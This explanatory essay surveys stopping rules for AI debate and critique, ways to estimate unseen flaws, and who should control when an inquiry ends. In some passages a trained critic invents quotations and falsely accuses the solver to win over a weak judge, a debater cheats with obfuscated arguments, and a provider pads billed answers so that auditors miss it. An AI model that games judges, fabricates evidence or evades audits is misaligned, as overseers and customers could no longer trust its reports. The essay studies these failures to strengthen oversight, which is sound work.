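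*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example of how stopping early can go wrong. Two AI systems debate where somebody should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could feel sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third, each time unaware of the next objection. In the original proposal, the debate therefore ends when a debater resigns because it has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide.

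#### Confidence is a weak signal

A simple alternative to the scoring rule is to end the debate once the judge is, say, 95% sure. But judges who reported more than 90% confidence were overconfident in all four of Michael and colleagues' conditions. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

Overconfidence affects the scoring rule too. A judge who reports 99.5% confidence believes that less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain and sees no reason to continue. If such judges are right 88% of the time, more than half a bit remains, enough to justify ten more rounds. Stopping at 99.5% would give them an average score of −0.92, only slightly better than if they had reported 50%.

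*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges of AI debates were underconfident. When the researchers kept only the verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of those verdicts were right. AI judges of the same debates were overconfident.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with more recent debaters and less reliable judges. After debate, human judges were right 61% of the time overall, 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, and 75% of the time when it was at least 85. Only 28% of verdicts met the threshold of 85.

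A threshold of 75% therefore meant 94% accuracy in one experiment and 74% in the other. Organisers who want to use a confidence threshold need to test it on their own judges and questions. They should also test it in debates that stop at the threshold, because both experiments measured confidence after a fixed three rounds. If a judge overreacts to each speech, a rule that stops the first time confidence passes 75% will end some debates at a temporary peak, much as peeking at results ends some studies during a lucky streak.

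#### A compulsory extra round

Michael and colleagues suggest making judges hear at least one more round after the first round and whenever they switch sides. A bigger reward for being right would be another way to discourage hasty decisions.

The compulsory round could have raised accuracy in the human debates from 84% to about 90% at most, if it had corrected all eight or so premature verdicts without causing new errors. That is close to the researchers' estimated ceiling of 92.5%, which is below 100% because some of the questions were flawed. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since the extra round also gives the dishonest debater another chance to persuade the judge. The rule also needs a cap on the number of rounds, because a judge who changes sides every round would otherwise never be allowed to stop.

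Adding a round after the judge changes sides suits debate better than consultancy. In a debate, the advocate who just lost the judge's support has a reason to attack the new opinion. In a consultancy, the extra round goes to the same adviser, who may have caused the judge's mistake.

### Fixed lengths

Most experiments avoid premature stopping by fixing the length of the debate. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds partly for this reason. Three rounds also let each debater make a case, criticise the opponent's and answer the criticism.

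Khan and colleagues tested other debate lengths on the same kind of story questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters and up to six rounds. The AI judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak judge, became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate. They infer that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on.

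Consultancy improved with length, because dishonest consultants became less convincing over time. The researchers suggest that asking questions may have made the judge less inclined to believe whatever the consultant said. In debates, however, human judges who could comment after each round were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The number of rounds made no significant difference in debate or consultancy. They said the result might change if developers trained models to debate, since trained debaters could learn to use later rounds to attack earlier claims.

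More turns helped in the first AI debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 85.2% of the time after four pixels and 88.9% after six, although the researchers had trained a separate judge for each length. Every turn added a true piece of evidence because debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, whereas a turn in a written debate may add only another assertion.

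There is also an argument against announcing the length, which is that a debater who knows which round is last can save a false claim for it, when nobody can reply. Michael and colleagues think this may help explain why earlier experiments with one or two turns failed to improve judges' accuracy. If the judge can always ask for another round, every claim may face a reply. This is plausible, but none of these studies directly compared announced and unannounced endings.

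### Newer models and trained debaters

The models in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are long out of date. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, again with three rounds, to argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among human judges who heard a debate alone. Three turns with a consultant did not help, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

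Some AI judges would have done better with no debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds, so a shorter debate might have done less harm.

Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 percentage points more from the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it held up in larger samples, organisers could save time by holding debates only when the judge is unsure, but then a judge who was confident in a false belief would never hear the other side.

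In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier suggestion that training might make further rounds useful. They trained one model both as a solver, which answered a maths problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged who had won, and its verdicts served as the reward. In some runs, the solver also wrote a rebuttal.

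In preliminary experiments, the rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This judge was most reliable when it saw a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy the standard judge achieved without one.

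An extra turn may therefore be most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone. Khan and colleagues, however, found that long debates hurt the weaker judge most. The two results come from different tasks and training, so neither gives a general rule about weak judges.

In debates before the weakened judge, the trained critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The trained solver's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics after reading a rebuttal.

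Turn length mattered as well as the number of turns. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which training made the solver more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

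For current AI debates, a short fixed length is a reasonable starting point, especially as Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided most of the benefit. As with panel discussions, an organiser should add rounds only if a pilot test shows that they help. Human judges who can stop whenever they like should hear at least two rounds.

### How long a debate needs to be in theory

Irving and colleagues linked the length of a debate to the difficulty of the question. They assume perfect debaters and a judge who can do only quick calculations. Without debate, the judge can answer only easy questions. If one debater can present a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. If an opponent can reply, the judge can also settle whether a proposal survives every objection.

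Computer scientists arrange such problems in levels called the polynomial hierarchy, and a debate with *n* statements corresponds to level *n*. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that each level contains problems that the previous one does not. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

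A debate's length has to fit the question, as counting prime numbers shows. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

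After ten rounds, the dispute still covers about a million numbers, and the judge has learned almost nothing about who is right, because nearly all the information arrives in the last round. A judge who looked only one round ahead would stop at the beginning. Under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, this would be the best decision, because thirty rounds would lose the judge 1.5 points, while removing all doubt between two equally likely answers would gain only 1.

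Some questions take too long to settle within the limit. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater should be able to argue that this is the case, and that the judge should reward a debater who defends that claim successfully. If debaters can't make this argument, the judge has to choose between two answers without enough evidence for either.

#### Long debates that take little of the judge's time

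A debate can be long without taking much of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the transcript a judge has to read. In its main technique, cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two values that went into it.

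For a calculation of *s* simple steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. With a million steps, that is about 23 bits of a transcript that contains a million results. Cross-examination would therefore take a judge little effort, and a penalty based on the transcript's length would greatly overstate the work of supervision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix the number of turns in advance, so the judge never has to decide when to stop.

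Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops that assumption and describes debates in which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. But this works only for some kinds of problems.

A dishonest debater with limited computing power can exploit obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the faulty step, so more rounds don't help. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. Michael and colleagues did not find it a significant problem in their debates over questions about stories.

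#### Many short debates instead of one long one

Prover–estimator debate, a method from 2025, avoids obfuscated arguments when the conclusion doesn't depend on every detail being right. It guarantees honest answers on average over many questions, and winning may require Bob to adapt to Alice's particular way of cheating. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method whose guarantee covers each question separately.

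In their example, Alice claims that most of the correct published papers on a subject support some assumption. If she says that two thirds of all the papers do, but most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be false examples. Bob then has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. But if she counts only 50 of 99 papers as support, one false example could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

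Each paper may itself need a debate about its supporting claims, and so on down to a claim that a person can judge directly. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim at each level, the chance that a single debate exposes Alice falls quickly with depth:

| Levels of supporting claims | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one debate exposes a lie | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Debates needed for a 95% chance | 11 | 47 | 191 |

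Winning one debate is weak evidence that Alice is honest. The organiser has to decide in advance how deep the debate should go and how many times to repeat it. Repeating the debate is still far less work than checking every claim, since splitting each claim into 99 at each of three levels produces about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgments only as answers to separate questions and assumes nothing about how those answers are related.

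#### Assumptions that the experiments do not meet

The proofs assume that the judge answers the final, small question correctly, but real judges make mistakes. In 38% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

In the theory, the honest debater also plays well enough to win, but in 46% of the same mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Carro and colleagues used models without debate training, and the trained critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to bluff.

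Perfect debaters narrow their disagreement to one point, and the judge can treat an unanswered claim as conceded. But in the experiments with opposing advocates, the judge read free-form arguments and weighed the whole transcript. Michael and colleagues chose not to tell judges to vote against anyone caught in a lie, because even an honest debater could misread the story.

In theory, the length a debate needs depends on the problem, but most experimenters use the same few rounds for every question. Their failure to find a benefit from longer debates therefore does not contradict the theory. However, the theory does not justify letting current models argue for thirty rounds, because it covers only debates in which each round narrows the dispute.

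## How many rounds of critique are enough?

Unlike a debate, which produces a verdict, a critique produces a list of flaws that may be incomplete. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the critique. A judge who only has to accept or reject a program can stop at the first serious flaw. A team that wants to repair the program needs to find every flaw, and it can't tell from a short list whether many remain.

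### One critique can be enough for a verdict

Elasky and colleagues studied the accept-or-reject case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. It also shows how often correct verdicts came from judges who had worked through the problem themselves.

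| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14 points | 99% | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | None | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | None | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 points | 88% | 91% |
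| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 100% | 100% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The three critic-judge pairs that improved met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough.

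Each debater normally spoke twice. When the researchers removed the second speeches, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

One critique may still miss some flaws. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a test of how well models find security flaws, models typically found only three or four of the nine flaws in a file. In C programs, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but 46% when each had nine.

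### Flaws found and flaws invented

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, with the aim of helping people check difficult work. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. But the models seemed to detect some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong, so a model's failure to point out a flaw was weak evidence that an answer was sound.

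*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each program, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

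Extra rounds of critique can catch more defects, but they can also flag more correct work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read 110 defective programs and 150 correct ones up to eight times each. All the defective programs had passed their visible tests and failed hidden ones. One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings flagged 30.0% of them, but also 16.0% of the correct programs. At these rates, if 10% of a company's programs were defective, about 83% of those flagged at least once in eight readings would be correct.

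Dong had decided in advance to treat the returns as flat if the eighth reading added less than 1 percentage point. It added 1.9 points. Another model met this condition, with a gain of only 0.2 points, but it had flagged just 4% of the defective programs. Its curve was flat because its verdicts hardly varied between readings. A rule that stops when new readings add little would have stopped there, with nearly all the defective programs still unflagged.

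#### Critiques of critiques

A further round can check the reported flaws instead of looking for new ones. Saunders and colleagues trained models to judge whether a critique was valid. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers rechecked 167 cases in which a correct program had been rejected, and accepted the program in 28 of them. Requiring two rejections would have removed about a sixth of these false alarms, though it could also have let some real bugs through.

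*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the idea to critiques of critiques of critiques. The method helped human evaluators, possibly because comparing two critiques is easier than judging a whole answer. The best number of levels is still unknown. Replies to the critic added little in Elasky and colleagues' debates, so a team should test whether a second level helps before adopting it.

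### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two statistical methods use repeated findings to estimate what the critics have missed.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next report will describe a new flaw:

(number of flaws reported exactly once) / (total number of reports).

Suppose critics have made 40 reports, many of them about the same flaws, and four flaws have been reported only once. The next report then has about a 10% chance (4/40) of describing a new flaw. To see why, imagine that any one of the 40 reports had arrived last. It would have described a new flaw only if no other report described the same one, which is true of four of the 40.

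*STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a computer tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Testers can stop when the chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour is low enough. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that companies that certify software set different limits for different levels of acceptable risk.

Capture-recapture estimates the number of flaws instead. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have tags. If one critic finds 12 flaws, another finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the second critic found half of the first critic's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is

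12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The critics have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four are unseen. The estimate is very uncertain with such small numbers. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 19.4 with a standard error of about 3, so the number of unseen flaws could plausibly be from zero to nine.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *Crowdtesting* (2018) turns it into a stopping rule for companies that pay many outside testers to find bugs. The company treats each batch of reports as a new capture and stops when the estimated total equals the number of bugs already found. With the two-list formula above, these numbers are equal only if one list contains every bug on the other. In practice, the company would usually stop at the first batch that contains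 no new bugs.

### Why the estimates can be wrong

Both methods miss flaws that none of the critics can see. Suppose the work in the last example contains another 15 flaws that neither critic can see. The critics would produce the same two lists, and the estimate would still be 20, although the true total is 35. The Good–Turing estimate has the same problem. If a model repeats one list five times, no flaw appears only once, so the estimated chance of a new finding is zero. That may be a good prediction for the same model, but a different critic could find something new immediately.

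Capture-recapture also underestimates the total when some flaws are much harder to find than others, even if the critics work independently. Suppose a program has 10 obvious flaws, which each of two critics has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each critic finds 12 flaws, with 8.4 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, although there are 40. The critics find about 16 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that one or two are unseen, when the true number is about 24.

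Dong's results show how much difficulty can vary between programs. If every defective program had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged at each reading, and the readings were independent, eight readings would have flagged about 60% of them, but they flagged 30%.

Many rare flaws can also remain undiscovered when the Good–Turing estimate is low. A 1% chance that the next report describes a new flaw could come from one undiscovered flaw that appears in 1% of reports, or from a thousand that each appear in one report in 100,000.

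Invented flaws have the opposite effect and make the work look worse than it is. If three of the second critic's 10 findings were false, the corrected total would be 12 × 7 / 6 = 14, and only one real flaw would be unseen instead of four. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had AI models scan the same code for security flaws five times and compared the results with those of a conventional scanner sold by Snyk, their employer. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, but 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared only once. By the Good–Turing formula, about 23% of further unmatched reports would be new, compared with less than 4% of further matched ones. A team that counted every report could keep searching mainly because its critics kept making new mistakes.

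Discarding one-off reports is risky because some may be right, and frequent reports can still be wrong. In all 25 runs on one project, the models reported a database vulnerability that the scanner had missed and that was probably real. They also reported a similar vulnerability in all 25 runs on another project, but in code that didn't use a database. Someone has to check the reports and decide which ones describe the same flaw before counting them.

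#### A different kind of critic

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on a related problem, estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from the logs. Using only two logs that tended to lose records during the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which missed different actions, raised this to 269. In other tests, the estimates failed with no sign of it in the results.

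For critiques, this suggests combining an AI reviewer with a method likely to miss different flaws, such as automated tests or a human specialist. As with AI judges, two models from different companies may miss the same flaws. A new method can find flaws even after many rounds of an old one. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) describes an AI-assisted review of GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform that had already undergone six professional audits in thirteen years. The review found 29 more confirmed vulnerabilities, although some may have been in code written after the audits.

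### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Researchers who conduct interviews use a simpler rule called saturation. They stop when new interviews no longer add themes, such as another reason why patients avoid doctors. The idea dates from a 1967 book by Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss. Researchers have often declared saturation without showing how they established it. A more precise version, by Francis and colleagues, requires an initial sample of, for example, ten interviews, followed by three in a row that add no new themes.

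Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, allow a small amount of new information. In their example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes. The researchers then count the new themes in each overlapping pair of interviews and stop when these amount to no more than 5% of the original 37:

| Interviews | New themes | Share of the first 37 |
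|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 7 | 19% |
| 6 and 7 | 4 | 11% |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 3% |

The researchers stop after the eighth interview. To test the rule, Guest and colleagues applied it to thousands of random samples from three completed studies. When the rule was met, the samples typically contained 78%, 79% and 64% of the themes found in the full studies. Requiring three interviews in a row with nothing new raised these figures to 90%, 89% and 76%.

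Missing a rare theme may do little harm if researchers mainly want to know what most people think, but missing a rare software flaw can be much more serious.

Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, used a similar rule with AI critics. They checked 7,152 lines of instructions for a group of AI agents, and Calboreanu corrected the defects between rounds:

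| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 15 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The audit ended after one round without findings, but Calboreanu recommends requiring two in a row. Two may still be too few. If each round independently has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, there is a 49% chance that two rounds will both miss it.

The rule by Guest and colleagues would also have stopped this audit after the ninth round. A rule that stopped after the first round in which critics found two or fewer defects would have ended it after the fourth and missed 14 of the 51 known defects. They found these defects late partly because they read one file at a time at first and did not read all eight together until the sixth round. Corrections may also have introduced or exposed other defects.

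Neither Good–Turing nor capture-recapture would have worked here, because the critics could not find a defect again once Calboreanu had corrected it. A team that wants to use these estimates has to run several critics on the same version before changing it.

### Severity matters more than the count

In the eighth round of Calboreanu's audit, the critics found only one defect, but it was the most consequential. One agent labelled a value "priority_score", while the next agent expected "fix_priority", so the system could have failed without an error message. Calboreanu rated five of the 51 defects as highly severe, and the critics found four of those five after the fourth round.

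A stopping rule should account for the severity of the flaws the next round might find, as well as their number. A 10% chance of finding a typo that would cost $20 is worth $2, while a 1% chance of preventing a $100,000 failure is worth $1,000. A team can apply the Good–Turing estimate to severe flaws alone. If one of the four one-off flaws in the earlier example is severe, the chance that the next report reveals a new severe flaw is roughly 1/40, or 2.5%. But this estimate depends on a single report, so it is very uncertain.

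Severity is also harder to judge than the type of flaw. When a panel of AI models classified 18 of the defects that Calboreanu had classified, its agreement with Calboreanu (kappa) was 0.80 for type but only 0.46 for severity. A team that plans to stop when no severe flaws turn up needs to define severity before it starts.

### Which rules have been tried on AI critics?

Researchers have tested few of these rules on AI critics. Dong's test of flattening returns and Calboreanu's clean round are two examples. Theodoro cites two projects that used capture-recapture. One estimated how complete an AI security audit was, and the other used AI judges to count wrong labels in a dataset. The second project's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

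Researchers have applied Good–Turing methods to AI models' answers, but apparently not to their critiques. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) asks a model the same question fifteen times to estimate how many other answers it might give, and proposes a correction because the standard estimate can be unreliable with so few answers. Guest and colleagues' interview rule also appears to be untested on AI critics.

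Planting known flaws is a more direct way to test a critic. If critics find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 12 real ones, they have probably found about three quarters of the real flaws and missed about four. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder for people to catch than natural ones, but the natural bugs were a biased sample because reviewers had already caught them in ordinary use.

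A test with planted defects can also be too easy. Calboreanu hid five defects in a 114-line document and gave it to a panel of models from four companies. Two of the models found all five in every run. This result is weak evidence of how many defects the panel would miss in a document sixty times as long.

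## Who should control the decision to stop?

A good stopping rule can still fail if whoever applies it benefits from a particular result or from collecting more judgments. A committee chair may have a favourite candidate, and an AI provider may earn more with every answer it generates. Either can benefit by choosing when to stop, without inventing any evidence.

### Persuading people with true evidence

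*A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), later published as the journal article *Influence through ignorance* (2007), analyses a leader who can collect evidence but can't hide it. Everyone sees each piece as soon as the leader does. The leader's only power is to end the inquiry, after which somebody else makes the decision. One example is the chair of a hiring committee, who can ask for another reference letter or call a vote.

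Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad, and the committee will hire anyone who is at least two-thirds likely to be good. Each reference letter is right two-thirds of the time, independently of the others. The chair wants to hire the candidate whether or not the candidate is good. If the first letter is favourable, the probability that the candidate is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the chair calls a vote. If the first letter is unfavourable, she asks for more and calls a vote as soon as favourable letters outnumber unfavourable ones.

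A good candidate will always get that lead eventually. Let *x* be the probability that a bad candidate does. The first letter is favourable with probability 1/3. Otherwise the candidate is one letter behind and has to gain a letter twice, once to draw level and once to take the lead, which has a probability of *x*². Therefore

*x* = 1/3 + (2/3)*x*²,

which gives *x* = 1/2. (The equation's other solution, 1, doesn't apply, because unfavourable letters tend to pull ahead when the candidate is bad.) The committee hires half of the bad candidates, although it would have hired none if it had learned the truth. In general, if the starting probability is *p* and the threshold is *t*, the share of bad candidates hired is

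*p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*).

With a threshold of 90% instead of two thirds, it would be 11%.

The committee correctly believes that two thirds of the candidates it hires are good, whereas people who peek at a significance test overstate their evidence. Knowing the chair's motive doesn't help the committee, because she has seen nothing that it hasn't. But when the probability that a candidate is good is exactly two thirds, hiring is no better for the committee than rejecting. It would have done equally well on average by rejecting everyone without reading a letter, so the chair gets the whole benefit of the inquiry.

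The committee can protect itself if it has another way to find out the truth. A threshold of two thirds implies that a bad hire does twice as much harm as a good hire does good. Suppose the committee could investigate the candidate on its own for a tenth of the value of a good hire. It would do so unless it was already at least 95% sure the candidate was good. To avoid an investigation, the chair would have to wait until favourable letters were five ahead, and only 3% of bad candidates ever get that far. Brocas and Carrillo show that the committee never has to investigate, because the possibility is enough to keep the inquiry going. According to USC, where they worked, competition between several sources of information also weakens the leader's influence and sometimes removes it.

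### When the evidence is expensive

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied the same conflict in drug approval, where a company pays for the trials and a regulator decides. If the company controls when to stop, it stops as soon as the evidence is good enough for approval, or when the results are so poor that continuing isn't worth the cost.

American drug regulators gained control in stages. A 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the regulator gradually got the power to demand more. After amendments in 1962, it could set the standard of evidence before research began.

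A regulator that can always ask for another trial tends to ask for too many, because it doesn't pay for them. Companies expect this and abandon drugs after disappointing early results, including some drugs that work. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard, because companies then continue their research for longer. The companies benefit too. Fixing the rule in advance is therefore useful even if nobody would cheat.

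The model also provides the main objection to leaving the decision to the judge. If research were free and delay harmless, a regulator that set the standard in advance would avoid every error. But if research is expensive enough, society does better when the company decides when to stop, because the regulator's demands would end too many promising projects. The model includes only the company's profits and the patients' gains and losses, so this conclusion is less convincing for products that could harm people who neither make nor use them.

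### AI providers that charge for every answer

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a provider that uses self-consistency, a vote among several answers from one model, and charges for each answer. The provider promises to follow a published stopping rule and shows the customer every answer on the bill, so the customer can check whether the provider should have stopped earlier. The paper proves that a dishonest provider can still generate extra answers and arrange the list so that all of them appear necessary.

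They simulated the scheme with three small open models and the Adaptive-Consistency rule at its usual 95% threshold:

| Questions | Median number of extra answers | Average number of extra answers |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0 | 3 to 14 |
| Advanced science | 0 | 1 to 23 |
| Competition maths | 3 to 5 | 70 to 101 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few questions produced hundreds or thousands of extra answers. Overcharging is easiest when the model's answers are almost evenly split, since an honest provider might also need many answers. The simulation allowed up to 5,000 extra answers per question, so the usual cap of 40 answers would prevent the worst cases. The results show what a provider could do but don't measure how often providers do it.

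An auditor who examines one list at a time can't reliably detect the scheme. Qiu and colleagues gave their auditor the most powerful statistical test available, set to flag an honest provider no more than 10% of the time. A provider who knows the test can stop adding answers just before triggering it. Making the test stricter or more lenient made little difference.

Pooling the evidence from many questions would make frequent overcharging harder to hide. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could also show that the provider ran the computation as promised, but Qiu and colleagues warn that this may be impossible for proprietary models. They doubt that concern for reputation is enough to prevent overcharging. A fixed price per question would remove the incentive to add answers, but the provider could then save money by generating too few.

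### Judge, neutral party, fixed length or random end

The hiring example shows that the way an inquiry ends matters a great deal. In every row of the table, the committee hires the candidate if, given the letters, the probability that the candidate is good is at least two-thirds.

| What ends the inquiry | Average number of letters | Good candidates hired | Bad candidates hired |
|---|---|---|---|
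| The chair's choice, up to nine letters | 4 | 94% | 47% |
| A fixed length of nine letters | 9 | 86% | 14% |
| A one-in-nine chance after each letter | 9 | 75% | 14% |
| A lead of three letters either way | 7 | 89% | 11% |

Letting the chair decide when to stop more than triples the share of bad candidates hired, compared with collecting a fixed number of letters. Stopping when either answer leads by three gives better results than the fixed number and takes fewer letters, because the rule treats both answers alike.

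The committee could apply that rule itself, since it wants the right answer. But judges can also stop too early by mistake, as some did in the debate experiments. A neutral party can apply the rule instead, much as a monitoring committee oversees a clinical trial. The main difficulty is giving that party enough access. An auditor who sees only the finished record may be unable to tell whether somebody has manipulated it, as the AI billing example shows.

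If the length is fixed in advance, nobody can exploit the decision to stop, but hard cases get no more turns than easy ones, and debaters can save false claims for the last turn. A random end keeps them from planning this, because they don't know which turn is the last, but it also makes some inquiries end almost immediately. With a one-in-nine chance of ending after each letter, about a fifth of inquiries stop after one or two letters, so the committee misses more good candidates.

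### How a random end can support honest reports

Ordinary prediction markets pay forecasters according to what happens. This is impossible for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as what effect a policy had. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying most forecasters according to the last forecaster's prediction instead.

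Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and give their own probability once. After each prediction, the market ends with a fixed probability. If the previous prediction was *q*₀, a forecaster gives *q* and the final prediction is *r*, the forecaster's score is

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

Suppose the previous prediction was 50%, Clara says 70% and the market ends at 80%. She scores 0.17 because she moved the prediction towards its final value. If she had said 30%, she would have scored −0.34.

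Clara maximises her expected score by reporting the probability she expects the last forecaster to give. If she is honest and the last forecaster has seen her prediction, that probability is her own, because she can't foresee which way later evidence will move it. She could gain by exaggerating if the last forecaster came right after her and relied on her report. The market therefore scores only forecasters whose reports many later ones had a chance to correct, and pays the last few a flat fee. Because the market ends at random, Clara can't know whether she will be among the last few, so she has a reason to take care with her prediction.

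Many later forecasters may be necessary. If each has independent evidence that is right two thirds of the time, the researchers' formula shows that 62 are enough to guarantee that one false report shifts the expected final prediction by less than 1 percentage point. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. With a 1% chance of ending after each report, Clara has a 54% chance of receiving a score instead of the flat fee with the weaker evidence, and a 90% chance with the stronger.

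The main objection is that the proof requires independent evidence, but AI models often share errors. The last model may therefore repeat the mistake of all the others, and a model that correctly disagreed would lose money. The forecasters could also coordinate, for example by all swapping "yes" and "no". All repeating the same number is less attractive than honesty because it earns them nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the method on people or AI models.

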